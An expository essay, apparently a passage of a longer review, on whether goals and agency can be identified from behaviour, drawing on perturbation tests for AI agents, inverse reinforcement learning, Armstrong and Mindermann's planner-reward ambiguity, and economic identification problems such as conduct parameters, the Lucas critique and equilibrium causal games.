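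Powers's test helps to identify a goal, but a fixed process can pass it. If somebody opens a window, a thermostat turns on the heating and cancels much of the disturbance. The disturbance is an object-level intervention, and the thermostat responds by following the same rule as before. If an electrician rewired the thermostat so that its heating signal switched on a cooler, it would keep making a cold room colder. But a person whose hand suddenly moved the knot the wrong way would soon learn to pull in the other direction. To tell the thermostat from the person, the experimenter has to change the mechanism between action and outcome, as in contingency degradation.

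### Perturbation tests for AI agents

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, call for AI agents to be studied through systematic observation and perturbation, as behavioural scientists study animals and people, because agents can get the same score in different ways. For example, two customer service agents might both satisfy a customer, one by asking questions and working out a solution, the other by immediately offering a refund. They suggest varying the difficulty of the complaint, since an agent that behaves the same way regardless of difficulty is probably following a superficial or scripted strategy.

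They cite a robotics case in which perturbation separated systems with similar scores. Simple oscillators that ignored the robot's sensors were competitive with learned walking policies on standard benchmarks. When the experimenters added noise to the sensors, the learned policies performed much worse, but the oscillators kept working. Cherep and colleagues also describe a tool that alters web pages while an AI agent shops, so researchers can measure how prices, ratings and other cues affect its choices.

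Many of these perturbations change what the agent observes, which is not enough to identify a decision-maker, because a fixed rule that picks the cheapest product also responds to a new price. A test closer to contingency degradation would change what happens after the agent picks a product, let the agent learn of the change, and then present the original pages again. If the agent then chose differently, a fixed rule from pages to purchases could not explain the difference.

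## The view that even unlimited experiments need assumptions about rationality

When a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it has learned to dislike, psychologists usually call this a habit. They assume that a rat with a goal would pursue it fairly sensibly. But a rat that disliked the food and was bad at getting what it wanted might press just as often. On a more sceptical view, every inference from behaviour to goals needs an assumption of this kind, even if the experimenter can change anything in the environment and give the system unlimited time to adapt.

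The strongest rationality assumption is that the system always does what is best for it. If that is true, experiments can reveal a great deal.

### Measuring a value by changing the odds

Suppose a mouse values cheese at 1, nothing at 0 and bread at an unknown amount b. It can go left for a piece of bread, or right for a gamble that yields cheese with probability g and nothing otherwise. The gamble's expected value is g × 1 + (1 − g) × 0 = g. If the mouse knows the odds and takes the gamble when g = 0.7, then b is at most 0.7. A single choice gives only this inequality, and a mouse that found bread worthless would make the same choice.

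The experimenter can then lower g, which is a mechanism intervention, and give the mouse time to learn the new odds. If it takes the bread at g = 0.4, b must lie between 0.4 and 0.7. Each test at the midpoint of the remaining range halves it, so ten choices narrow a range of 1 to less than 0.001. The value of g at which the mouse switches from the bread to the gamble equals b. If the mouse prefers bread even to certain cheese, the experimenter can offer it a choice between certain cheese and a gamble on bread.

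### Recovering rewards from several environments

The same idea applies to longer tasks. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. The experimenter chooses how actions move the agent between states and observes an optimal policy. In every state, the agent's action must do at least as well as each alternative, which gives linear inequalities that the rewards must satisfy. Each new environment adds inequalities, which can rule out more of the possible rewards. If the experimenter can set up any environment, a small (logarithmic) number of experiments recovers the reward as fully as is possible in theory.

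Some ambiguity remains after any number of experiments. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this as a difference in units, like dollars and cents. A constant reward is also consistent with the results of any series of experiments. They therefore require their method to find the right reward only when the agent's reward is not constant, which means assuming that the agent wants something.

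Repeated choices raise another difficulty, because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads. Cao and colleagues work this out for agents that get a bonus for keeping their choices random. If such an agent takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the rewards that explain its policy are exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(next state)]

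Here λ is the weight on the bonus and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. The observer can freely choose the function v, which gives the value of being in each state. With three squares and two directions, for example, there are six rewards to find but the policy has only three independent probabilities, so three numbers remain free.

A second discount factor can remove this freedom. Suppose going right gives the mouse an immediate advantage d over going left, and an advantage w one step later, after which the episode ends. With λ = 1, the log-odds of going right are d + γw. If the mouse goes right 80% of the time when γ = 0.9, the log-odds are about 1.4, which is consistent with d = 1.4 and w = 0, but also with d = 0.5 and w = 1. If it also goes right 73% of the time when γ = 0.5, the log-odds there are about 1.0, and only d = 0.5 and w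 = 1 fit both observations. An experimenter could imitate the lower discount factor by ending more episodes before the later reward arrives.

Observing the agent in a second environment can also identify the reward, if the two environments differ in the right way. Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. These additions cancel along any path, except for an amount fixed by the starting state, so the best policy doesn't change. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if different shapings in the two environments lead to the same reward.

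The positive results of Amin and Singh and of Cao and colleagues also depend partly on the form of reward they allow. Ng and colleagues' shaping bonus leaves optimal policies unchanged in every environment if the agent can be rewarded for particular moves from one state to another. Amin and Singh attach rewards only to states, and Cao and colleagues only to states and actions, so a bonus of this kind would change with the environment. Skalse and Abate have since studied the partial identifiability of rewards more generally, and Jørgensen and colleagues cite their work for the point that behaviour does not usually identify a reward.

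Assumptions about rationality can also be easy to overlook. According to Cao and colleagues, many methods of inverse reinforcement learning implicitly treat the agent as short-sighted, because they interpret its action probabilities directly as immediate rewards. This may work well for copying the agent in familiar conditions, but a wrong reward can give wrong predictions when conditions change.

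### Dropping the assumption of optimality

Suppose the mouse with the bread switches to the gamble at g = 0.5. If the mouse is optimal, b = 0.5. But it might underrate gambles, treating a probability of g as g². The gamble is then worth 0.25 to it, so b = 0.25.

Making the bread uncertain as well does not help. If the bread comes with probability h, the optimal mouse switches at g = 0.5h. The mouse that underrates gambles switches when g² = 0.25h², which also gives g = 0.5h. More complicated gambles might separate these two mice, but other explanations will always fit.

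Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in general. A planner p, including its biases and mistakes, and a reward R are compatible if p turns R into the observed policy π. For any policy, every reward is compatible with some planner, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward. They call this a no-free-lunch result, after similar theorems about learning and optimisation.

Testing the mouse in more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity. If an experimenter tried every combination of ice, cheese and bread and recorded what the mouse learned to do in each, the result would be a larger policy, and the same proof would apply to it. A suitable choice of planner would make that policy compatible with a love of bread, a hatred of cheese or complete indifference.

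This matters to anyone who acts on the inferred reward. Suppose a helper can give the mouse cheese or throw the cheese away, and each outcome may be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the mouse. If the helper always gives it cheese, the mouse could lose as much as 2 compared with the better option. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that no policy can guarantee a loss below half of the worst possible one, so below 1 in this example.

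### Sought or avoided

Replacing R with −R flips the sign of every decision rule's expected value, so the best rule for R is the worst for −R. A mouse that loves cheese and always does what best satisfies its preferences will therefore behave exactly like a mouse that hates cheese and always does what least satisfies its preferences, whatever the experimenter does to the ice or the cheese.

| Mouse | Original conditions | Cheese moved to the left (q = 0.1) | Variable labelled as utility |
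|---|---|---|---|
| Loves cheese, does what is best for it | Right | Left | U |
| Hates cheese, does what is worst for it | Right | Left | U |
| Hates cheese, does what is best for it | Left | Right | U |
| Loves cheese, does what is worst for it | Left | Right | U |

Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives all four mice the same labels, because a terminal edge shows only that the decision rule responds to where the cheese is. The experimenter can see which mice run towards the cheese and which run away, but can't tell whether a mouse that runs towards the cheese loves or hates it without assuming something about the mouse's competence. Kenton and colleagues make that assumption by requiring every agent to play a best response.

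A similar reversal makes it impossible to recognise good regulation from information flow alone. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, compare two controllers that are supposed to copy a random bit. In each, a sensor reads the bit and a memory passes it to an output, with some errors along the way, but one controller also inverts the bit. Every step carries the same amount of information in both, yet the inverting controller succeeds 21.2% of the time and the other 78.8%. If the task were to produce the opposite bit, the inverting controller would do better.

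A mouse that reliably did the worst thing for itself would soon starve, which is a good reason to prefer the ordinary explanation. But this reasoning assumes something about where the mouse's planner came from, and that the mouse wants what keeps it alive. Armstrong and Mindermann reject a similar argument about people, because human goals are not the same as what evolution selects for.

This ambiguity is fairly harmless when the question is only whether the mouse is a decision-maker, since D is a decision node in every row of the table. But it is a severe problem for a helper that plans to give the mouse what it wants.

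### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

A natural choice is the simplest pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Adding a little code that applies the planner to the reward turns this program into one that produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann give three explanations of a mouse that always heads right: it ignores rewards, it likes heading right, or it dislikes heading right and does whatever it dislikes most. Each comes close to this limit because it takes only a few extra lines of code to build from the policy. A simplicity prior therefore ranks these degenerate planner-reward pairs among the best explanations. It also can't determine whether the mouse seeks or avoids cheese, because reversing both the planner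 and the reward adds almost nothing to the program.

For an ideal mouse, "it wants cheese and does what is best for it" is also very short, so the explanations are roughly tied on simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for people the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of a person has to include how strong each such bias is and which choices count as mistakes, and the policy alone does not contain those judgements.

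This last step is a conjecture, supported by the fact that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational. The argument also needs a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could express the sensible pair in a single character. But other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Counting running time as well as length still gives the degenerate pairs low complexity. Penalising the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, since a degenerate pair can put nearly all its complexity in the other part.

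Yet people judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", the paper's term for beliefs about likely goals and sensible behaviour that people cannot get from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions would let researchers infer the rest from data.

### Looking inside the system

An obvious alternative is to examine how the system makes its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls, which ends the hand. Her call is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will.

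Her algorithm could show which outcome she wants. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below half, she wants him to win. But a researcher can only read the algorithm this way by knowing that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, and quantities in a brain have no labels.

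Rajcic and Søgaard raise further doubts about finding goals inside a system. A mouse may be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 linear neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Another classifier, trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because running each network on examples of both tasks would presumably reveal its task. But it does illustrate that networks can reach the same goal with very different internals, which makes the goal hard to infer from them.

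### Agents relative to a standard of rationality

Jørgensen and colleagues build the assumption about rationality into their definition of an agent. Their rationality relation specifies which decision rules count as rational for a given utility function in each setting of the other mechanisms. A variable is an agent, relative to that relation and utility, if its mechanism always follows one of those rules. If rationality means best response and the utility is constant, even the ice is an agent. They note that describing the ice this way leads to no false predictions, but also to no informative ones.

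Their requirement that a non-trivial agent's rule must change with the other mechanisms excludes the ice and the ordinary clockwork mouse. It does not exclude the toy whose steering is linked to the cheese dispenser, because that toy's rule does change, and any rule is a best response when utility is constant. To exclude the toy, the modeller has to rule out constant utilities or check, as Kenton and colleagues do, that the rule stops responding to the other mechanisms when the toy's direction has no effect.

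Jørgensen and colleagues also treat utility as a function of the variables, not as a node in the graph. Suppose one agent wants more bicycles in the world and another wants fewer. If each had its own utility node, the two nodes would be connected by logic, not by cause and effect, and no experiment could change one without changing the other. With utility as a function, both agents can care about the same variable. Each agent's function specifies whether that agent wants more or less of the variable, which the graph's arrows don't show.

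### When several agents count as one

A short calculation explains why Jørgensen and colleagues can treat the actor and the critic as a single agent that maximises the reward. In their model, action a leads to state 1 with probability s_a and to state 0 otherwise, and the two states give a reward with probabilities r₁ and r₀. The critic's best prediction for action a is

(1 − s_a) r₀ + s_a r₁

The critic's prediction for each action equals the expected reward from that action, so an actor that maximises the prediction also maximises expected reward. For example, suppose the two actions lead to state 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7, and r₀ = 0.1 and r₁ = 0.9. The critic predicts 0.26 and 0.66, so the actor takes the second action. If r₀ and r₁ swap values, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor takes the first. A model with one agent and no critic gives the same action as the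 actor in each case.

The one-agent model covers changes to the states and the rewards, but not changes to the critic. If the critic's rule is fixed, the actor does not respond to new rewards, so the one-agent model fails. The number of agents therefore depends partly on which interventions the modeller wants to describe.

The number of agents can depend on the standard of rationality, even when the variables and payoffs stay the same. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same utility: 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 if they differ. A single agent in charge of both choices would always choose 1 twice. Under best response, two agents can both keep choosing 0 because neither gains by switching alone, so sharing a goal is not enough to make them equivalent to a single agent. If each expects the other to adapt to its choice,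 both choose 1, and the pair is equivalent to a single agent.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, whose votes determined how much each country polluted. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tested whether a model with one agent per country could predict the new pollution levels. For comparison, they calculated the error from predicting that nothing would change.

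| Voting method | Error with one agent per country | Error if nothing changes | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The result for honest reporting is unsurprising, because that method maximises the citizens' total utility, which has the same mathematical form as the utility the model gives to a country. The success with median voting is more informative, because nothing guaranteed it. The failure with a random citizen is harder to interpret, because much of the error probably comes from not knowing who will decide, and not finding a suitable translation between the two models does not prove that none exists.

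### Labels that depend on the modeller

The choice of variables affects the labels even when the experiments are perfect. If a researcher never records the cheese, X has no recorded effects to remove. The arrow from X̃ to D̃ then passes both parts of the test for a terminal edge, so the procedure labels the mouse's position as its utility.

Adding variables can change the label in the other direction. If the researcher also records how full the mouse is, and keeps it equally full whether or not it gets cheese, the mouse may stop responding to where the cheese is. Fullness then becomes the utility, and the cheese becomes a chance variable. Kenton and colleagues call such a choice of variables a frame. *Agency is Frame-Dependent*, a 2025 paper by Abel, Barreto and colleagues, argues more generally that one can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference.

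Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include the parts of the environment that an agent might influence or value. They also recommend choosing logically independent variables, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. This advice excludes many bad models, but it leaves the modeller to decide how much detail to include, which can affect whether the procedure finds an agent.

The description of a goal can also always be made more specific. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that wants cheese would still run for it if it could eat it only later, or if somebody had separated out the proteins. An experimenter can answer such questions by delaying the cheese or taking it apart. But experimenters can compare only the descriptions that somebody has thought of, and adding a condition to a goal always produces another description to test. Rajcic and Søgaard accept measures of goal-directedness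 as practical tools if researchers state these assumptions openly and use the measures only in suitable settings.

The experimenter also has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins. LuValle and colleagues include the boundary, the scale of observation and the length of the experiment in the experimental set-up. They study rows of cells that switch between two states according to simple rules. They designate some neighbouring cells as the candidate agent, flip a cell inside or outside that region, and track how far the effects cross the boundary. Their index of direction is positive if effects travel mostly outwards and negative if mostly inwards.

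For one pair of rules, the index was −0.438 when the region was six cells wide and +0.115 when it was twenty. The cells inside the region followed a different rule from those outside, so widening the region changed the system as well as the observer's boundary. The experiment shows that the measure depends on how the system is built and divided, but it does not show how much of the change in the index came from moving the boundary alone.

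### Is this any worse than ordinary causal discovery?

A defender of the experimental approach can reply that all causal discovery is relative to the chosen variables. If a researcher leaves X out of the chain D → X → U, the graph shows a direct arrow from D to U. This is not usually taken to mean that causation is subjective, because "direct" means only that the effect does not pass through another variable in the model. Similarly, a terminal edge shows that a variable matters for reasons that do not pass through another variable in the model.

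This is a good answer to the worry about missing variables. The models with and without cheese give different labels, but they predict the same behaviour from the mouse in any experiment that both can describe. The larger model also explains why the smaller one labelled the mouse's position as its utility. A researcher who suspects that a variable is missing can add it and test again.

The answer works less well for the number of agents. The two agents with a shared utility count as one agent under one standard of rationality but as two under another, and the example leaves out no variables. An experimenter could watch whether the pair ever gets stuck at 0, which would be evidence about how they choose, but the modeller would still have to decide what counts as rational before counting the agents.

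Experiments on an agent's choices cannot resolve the ambiguity between its planner and its reward. When two ordinary causal models disagree about the direction of an arrow between recorded variables, an experiment on those variables can usually show which is right. But no experiment on a mouse's choices can distinguish a mouse that loves cheese and chooses competently from one that hates cheese and always chooses what it likes least, however many variables the researcher records. To tell them apart, the researcher needs an assumption about competence, and has to justify it by something other than the mouse's choices.

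The difference between the living mouse and the clockwork one is more secure, because it does not depend on what the living mouse wants. Other cases are less clear, such as a superstitious mouse that turns round whenever the cheese moves, even on a floor that carries it at random. This mouse fails the second part of the test for a terminal edge, just like the toy with the linked steering. To decide whether it is a device or a decision-maker with a mistaken belief about the floor, the experimenter again has to assume something about how it reasons.

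## Whether naturally occurring variation can replace experiments

An experimenter can move a mouse's cheese, but economists can rarely redesign a market to see how its firms respond. They have to rely on changes that happen anyway, such as a rise in incomes or a new tax. Such a change can serve as a mechanism intervention if it alters the consequences of a firm's choices and the firm has time to learn about it. But some kinds of change reveal nothing about how firms decide, even if the record contains many of them.

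### Two industries with the same prices

Economists who study market power want to know whether firms take the market price as given or consider that producing more lowers it. They often don't know a firm's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, so they must infer both its costs and its behaviour from prices and quantities.

Suppose buyers pay P = 10 − Q per unit when an industry produces Q units. A monopolist with a constant marginal cost of 2 earns revenue of (10 − Q)Q, so its marginal revenue is 10 − 2Q. Profit is highest when this equals 2, which gives Q = 4 and P = 6. Now suppose many small price-taking firms supply the market instead, and the industry's marginal cost is 2 + Q. They expand until price equals marginal cost, so 10 − Q = 2 + Q, which also gives Q = 4 and P = 6.

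| Demand | Monopolist | Price-taking industry |
|---|---|---|
| P = 10 − Q | Q = 4, P = 6 | Q = 4, P = 6 |
| P = 14 − Q | Q = 6, P = 8 | Q = 6, P = 8 |
| P = 14 − 2Q | Q = 3, P = 8 | Q = 4, P = 6 |

In the second row, buyers will pay 4 more than before for any quantity, and the two industries still match. In the third row, the original demand curve has rotated around the point where both industries started. Four units still sell at 6, so the price-takers have no reason to change their output. The monopolist produces less, because each extra unit now lowers the price by 2 instead of 1.

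More shifts of the first kind would not help. If demand is P = a − Q, the monopolist produces (a − 2)/2 and charges (a + 2)/2, which equals 2 + Q whatever the value of a. The monopolist's prices and quantities therefore always lie on the price-takers' supply curve.

Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, used rotations of this kind to show that economists can estimate how firms compete without data on costs or profits. When demand is P = a − bQ, the relationship is

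P = marginal cost + θbQ

Here θ is the conduct parameter. It is 0 for price-takers, 1 for a monopolist or a perfect cartel, and 1/n when n identical firms each choose their output taking the others' output as given. If marginal cost is 2 + cQ, the price is 2 + (c + θb)Q. While b stays at 1, the data determine only the sum c + θ. When b changes to 2, they also determine c + 2θ, and the two sums together determine c and θ.

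The rotation shows only whether the rule for choosing output responds to the mechanism that links output to price. The conduct parameter does not separate decision-makers from fixed processes, because the small firms also maximise profit, yet a machine that always supplied along the curve P = 2 + Q would match them in every row.

### Which changes in demand are enough

The rotation changed both the intercept and the slope of the demand curve. Matsumura and Otani (2024), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, prove that economists need both changes to identify conduct. If only the intercept or only the slope varies, a different pairing of conduct and costs fits the data equally well.

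For example, suppose demand is P = 10 − bQ and only the slope b varies. The monopolist with a marginal cost of 2 always charges 6 and sells 4/b units. A price-taking industry with a constant marginal cost of 6 does the same. This industry differs from the price-taking one in the table, but an economist who doesn't know the costs can't rule it out.

In general, Matsumura and Otani find that conduct and costs are unidentified exactly when demand has the form

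P = Q^α × r(X) + s(Q), with α ≠ −1/θ

where X stands for the outside influences on demand, such as income. When α = 0 these influences move only the intercept, and in the linear case α = 1 they move only the slope. The excluded value of α is a curious exception. For a monopolist it gives P = r(X)/Q + s(Q), so a change in X adds the same sum to revenue whatever the output. The monopolist ignores the change, while price-takers would respond to it.

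This result corrects a theorem that economists had accepted for decades. Lau (1982), in *On identifying the degree of competitiveness from industry price and output data*, claimed that, except in one special case, conduct cannot be identified whenever all outside influences act on demand through a single index. But the rotation in the table uses only one index, r, which rises from 1 to 2 in the formula P = 6 + r(4 − Q). Matsumura and Otani trace the error to a step where Lau constructs an alternative cost function without checking that it is independent of demand conditions.

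A short record may not settle the matter, even with the right kind of variation. A price-taking industry could reproduce all three of the monopolist's outcomes if its marginal cost were 8 at three units, 6 at four and 8 at six. An economist who assumes that marginal cost follows a straight line can reject this explanation. One who doesn't could wait for a demand curve such as P = 18 − 2Q. The monopolist would again produce four units but would charge 10 instead of 6. A price-taking industry could not match both outcomes, because its marginal cost at four units would have to be both 6 and 10.

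The estimates also depend on the model of competition. Matsumura and Otani cite Corts, who argued in 1999 that the method can be inaccurate if firms behave in ways the model doesn't cover. For instance, firms that collude because they expect to meet again may produce the same output as a monopolist, yet the estimate of θ may differ from 1.

*Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987) shows what economists can learn from market data if they accept such assumptions. The study compared a collusive model of the car makers with a competitive one, keeping its hypotheses about cost and demand fixed. The collusive model fitted the data for 1954 and 1956, while the competitive model fitted the data for 1955, which supports the idea of a one-year price war. The result held under alternative specifications, but it still relies on explicit models of production costs and demand.

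### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about the models governments used to predict the effects of their policies. Those models relied on past relationships, such as how much households spend when their income rises. Lucas argued that these relationships reflect people's decision rules, which depend on the policies in force. When a government changes its policy, people revise their rules, and the old relationships may no longer hold.

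Suppose a household can borrow and save at 5% interest and spreads any gain evenly over the future. If its income rises by £100 for a single year, it spends about £5 a year more. If the rise is permanent, it spends £100 a year more. If the rise starts at £100 and shrinks by a tenth each year, it spends about £33 a year more.

An economist who studied a century of slowly fading income changes would find that households spend a third of any rise, and might then predict that a one-off £100 tax rebate would raise spending by £33. But a household that knew the rebate was a one-off would spend about £5.

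The century of data contains plenty of variation in income but none in how long the changes last, so it resembles a long series of parallel shifts in demand. If the record also covered a period when income changes were brief, the economist could see whether the household's rule changed. A household that mechanically spent a third of every rise would carry on as before, but so would one that hadn't yet noticed that the changes had become shorter. The same ambiguity arises with a mouse that hasn't had time to learn about the ice.

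### Choices with later consequences

Economists face another identification problem when today's choice affects tomorrow's options. In John Rust's example, a maintenance manager decides each month whether to replace a bus's engine. Replacing it is expensive, but keeping an old engine may raise running costs and lead to a breakdown. Economists can see from the records how often the manager replaces engines at each mileage.

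In 1994 Rust showed that a record of this kind, however long, cannot identify the manager's utilities without further assumptions. At each mileage there is one replacement probability but two unknown utilities, one for keeping the engine and one for replacing it. The weight the manager gives to the future is also unknown. A manager who often replaces old engines may find them very costly to run now, or may be worried about later breakdowns.

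Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that the choices determine the remaining utilities once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the influences that the record omits, and the utility of one reference action at every mileage. An invoice for a new engine might supply the reference value.

Analysts sometimes set the reference utility to zero. The model will still fit the manager's past choices, but it may give wrong predictions if engines start to wear out faster. A wrong reference value at one mileage affects how attractive reaching that mileage looks, and faster wear changes how often the buses reach it.

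Natural variation can reveal the discount factor if it changes the later consequences of a choice without changing the immediate ones. Suppose two buses have the same mileage and running costs, but one will move to a hilly route next month, where an old engine is likely to fail. If the manager knows about the move but replaces both engines equally often, the manager appears to give the future no weight. If the manager replaces the engine of the bus that is moving more often, the size of the difference shows how much weight the manager gives the future.

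This approach, like the methods for recovering rewards from several environments, assumes that somebody is maximising something. It can identify what the manager values once the analyst has labelled engine replacement as a decision.

### Mechanisms that vary together

To find the label itself, a researcher might look for rules that change when the environment does. Kenton and colleagues discuss a principle, common in causal machine learning, that the mechanisms of a system are independent, meaning that changing one does not change the others and knowing one gives no information about the others. In their example, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same everywhere.

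Decision rules like the living mouse's violate this principle because they depend on how the rest of the system works. Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods based on the principle are unsuitable for data that agents helped generate, unless researchers can first find out which mechanisms depend on one another.

The failure of the principle could also be a clue that an agent is present. Suppose a researcher films mice in ten barns after they have finished learning. The cheese is usually on the right in every barn, but in five of them the ice is so slippery that a mouse usually ends up on the side it did not choose. If the mice head left in those five barns and right in the others, their rules vary with the ice exactly as best responses would. If a toymaker instead put one clockwork mouse in each barn and set its direction by tossing a coin, the probability of this pattern would be 1 in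 1,024.

More film from one barn doesn't strengthen this argument, because the ice there never changes. The researcher needs film from more barns, with enough from each to work out both the rule and the slipperiness. Kenton and colleagues assume access to experimental data and leave for future work when agents can be discovered from observational data. The clue can mislead in at least two ways.

### A common cause of the rule and the environment

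Suppose cold weather makes the ice slippery and also stiffens a spring in a clockwork mouse, which makes the mouse turn left. In warm barns the ice grips well and the mouse turns right. The mouse will appear to adapt perfectly to the ice in all ten barns. An experimenter could roughen the ice in a cold barn without warming the mouse and see that it still turns left, but the film includes no cold barn with rough ice.

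The same problem can arise in the market example if whatever rotates demand from P = 10 − Q to P = 14 − 2Q also raises the price-takers' marginal cost from 2 + Q to 5 + Q. An increase in the price of oil might do both, if buyers can use oil instead of the product and firms need oil to make it. The price-takers would then produce where 14 − 2Q = 5 + Q, which gives Q = 3 and P = 8, the same output and price that the monopolist would choose after the rotation.

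Economists avoid this by assuming that the influence on demand has no effect on costs. Matsumura and Otani's theorem and Bresnahan's original argument both rely on this assumption. A researcher might defend it with evidence about how the firms make their product, but may not be able to tell from the prices and quantities alone if it is false.

A common cause can make a fixed process look like an agent only if it produces the right pattern. If cold weather turned the clockwork mouse to the right, the mouse's rule would still vary with the ice, but it would miss the cheese in most episodes. A researcher can exclude many accidental links by checking whether the changes are improvements, but must assume what the mouse wants and that it is competent.

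### Shoppers who choose at random

Systems can respond sensibly to changes without having any reason to. Economists usually say that people buy less of something when its price rises because they weigh its benefits against its cost. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that shoppers who choose at random would also buy less on average, because a higher price limits what they can afford.

Suppose each shopper has £12 to spend on bread and cheese, which both cost £1 per unit. A shopper who chooses at random is equally likely to divide the money in any proportion, and so buys six units of bread on average. If the price of bread doubles, the average falls to three. Even if every shopper also receives £6, just enough to buy the old average basket at the new prices, the average is only 4.5.

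Shoppers who carefully weigh their options and always prefer to spend half their money on each product would buy the same amounts on average. Total sales therefore cannot distinguish the two groups, whatever happens to prices and incomes. Individual shoppers' records could, because the careful shoppers would all buy the same basket, but so would machines programmed to split their money equally.

Becker also considered inert shoppers, who keep buying their old basket for as long as they can afford it. When the price of bread rises, some of them have to change what they buy, and as a group they tend to buy less bread.

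In all these cases, the price is an input to a rule that stays the same. A more informative change would affect what shoppers get from the bread without affecting what anyone can afford. For example, a poor harvest might spoil the bread's taste while the price stayed at £1, much as an experimenter might put a rat off its food. People who care about taste would then buy less, while the random shoppers would buy as much as before.

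The two-part test for a terminal edge also shows that the random shoppers' response to the price of bread cannot be due to what the bread does for them. Suppose the shop replaced every basket at the door with the same standard hamper, and everyone knew it. The amount of bread a shopper chose would then have no effect, but the random shoppers would still choose less of it when its price rose.

### Equilibrium causal games

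Natural variation is harder to interpret when several decision-makers respond to one another. In *Equilibrium Causal Games*, Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026) combine a game with a causal model that allows loops, and ask what a researcher can learn from its equilibria. Because they specify the players and their payoffs in advance, their results concern how the players affect one another and do not show how to discover which variables are decisions.

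In the simplest version, each player's action depends linearly on the other players' actions and on a random disturbance. A matrix B contains the strength of each response. Suppose two producers each cut output by half a unit for each extra unit the other produces. If their disturbances are independent and have equal variance, their outputs have a correlation of −0.8.

A different pair of producers could generate the same record. The first might ignore the second, while the second cuts its output by 0.8 units for each extra unit the first makes. With suitable disturbances, the variances and correlations would match those of the original pair. If the disturbances are normally distributed, no amount of passive data can distinguish the two pairs. But forcing the second producer to make one more unit would reduce the first producer's output by half a unit in the original pair and leave it unchanged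 in the new one.

Dadgostari and Nazemi prove that this ambiguity is typical of groups in which everyone may respond to everyone else and nothing outside the group affects any member. In one example with three variables, two models have the same variances and correlations, but a one-unit increase in one variable is predicted to change another by 0.218 under one model and by −1.352 under the other.

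Natural variation can resolve the ambiguity if it affects one player at a time. For example, a strike at the first producer's factory would affect the second producer's output only by changing the first's. The second producer's response is −0.5 if it adds half a unit for each unit the first loses, and −0.8 if it adds 0.8 units. Disturbances that don't follow a normal distribution can also help, because they create patterns in the data that correlations don't capture.

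The problem is worse if the researcher doesn't know what the instruments measure. Suppose two meters monitor the producers, and each might record a mixture of both outputs. In the first model, the producers ignore each other and each meter records only its own producer's output. In the second, each producer raises its output by half a unit for every extra unit the other produces, and each meter records its own producer's output minus half of the other's.

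Now suppose something adds one unit to the first producer's output before either producer responds. In the first model, the outputs rise by 1 and 0, and so do the readings. In the second, the outputs rise by 1.33 and 0.67, but the readings still rise by 1 and 0 because the meters cancel the effect of the producers' responses to each other. Dadgostari and Nazemi prove that when both the responses and the meters are unknown, no number of such shifts can separate the two.

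To tell the two models apart, the researcher needs a mechanism intervention, which cuts one player off from the others' influence. If the second producer's output is held fixed, an extra unit from the first changes the meter readings by 1 and 0 in the first model, but by 1 and −0.5 in the second. In general, the researcher has to intervene this way on every player, or on all but one if the remaining player directly affects everyone else. Fewer interventions may be enough if the researcher already knows which players can affect which, or how the meters work.

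This result and Bresnahan's are both about shifts that leave an essential relationship unchanged. Ordinary market data can provide Bresnahan's solution, because a change in something like the price of a substitute may rotate demand without anyone planning it. An accident that isolates one player from all the others while the meters keep working as before is probably much rarer.

Dadgostari and Nazemi also simulate an electricity market with five producers, in which a carbon tax of $30 a ton reduces total emissions by 22.2%. A model with the correct equations for the game predicts every producer's new output exactly. A model trained only on changes in demand has an average error of 13.5 megawatt-hours per producer, because its training data include no cost changes. But a model trained on data that include cost changes also predicts output almost perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that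 knowing the structure of a game can make up for missing variation, but it doesn't show that the structure can be identified from the data.

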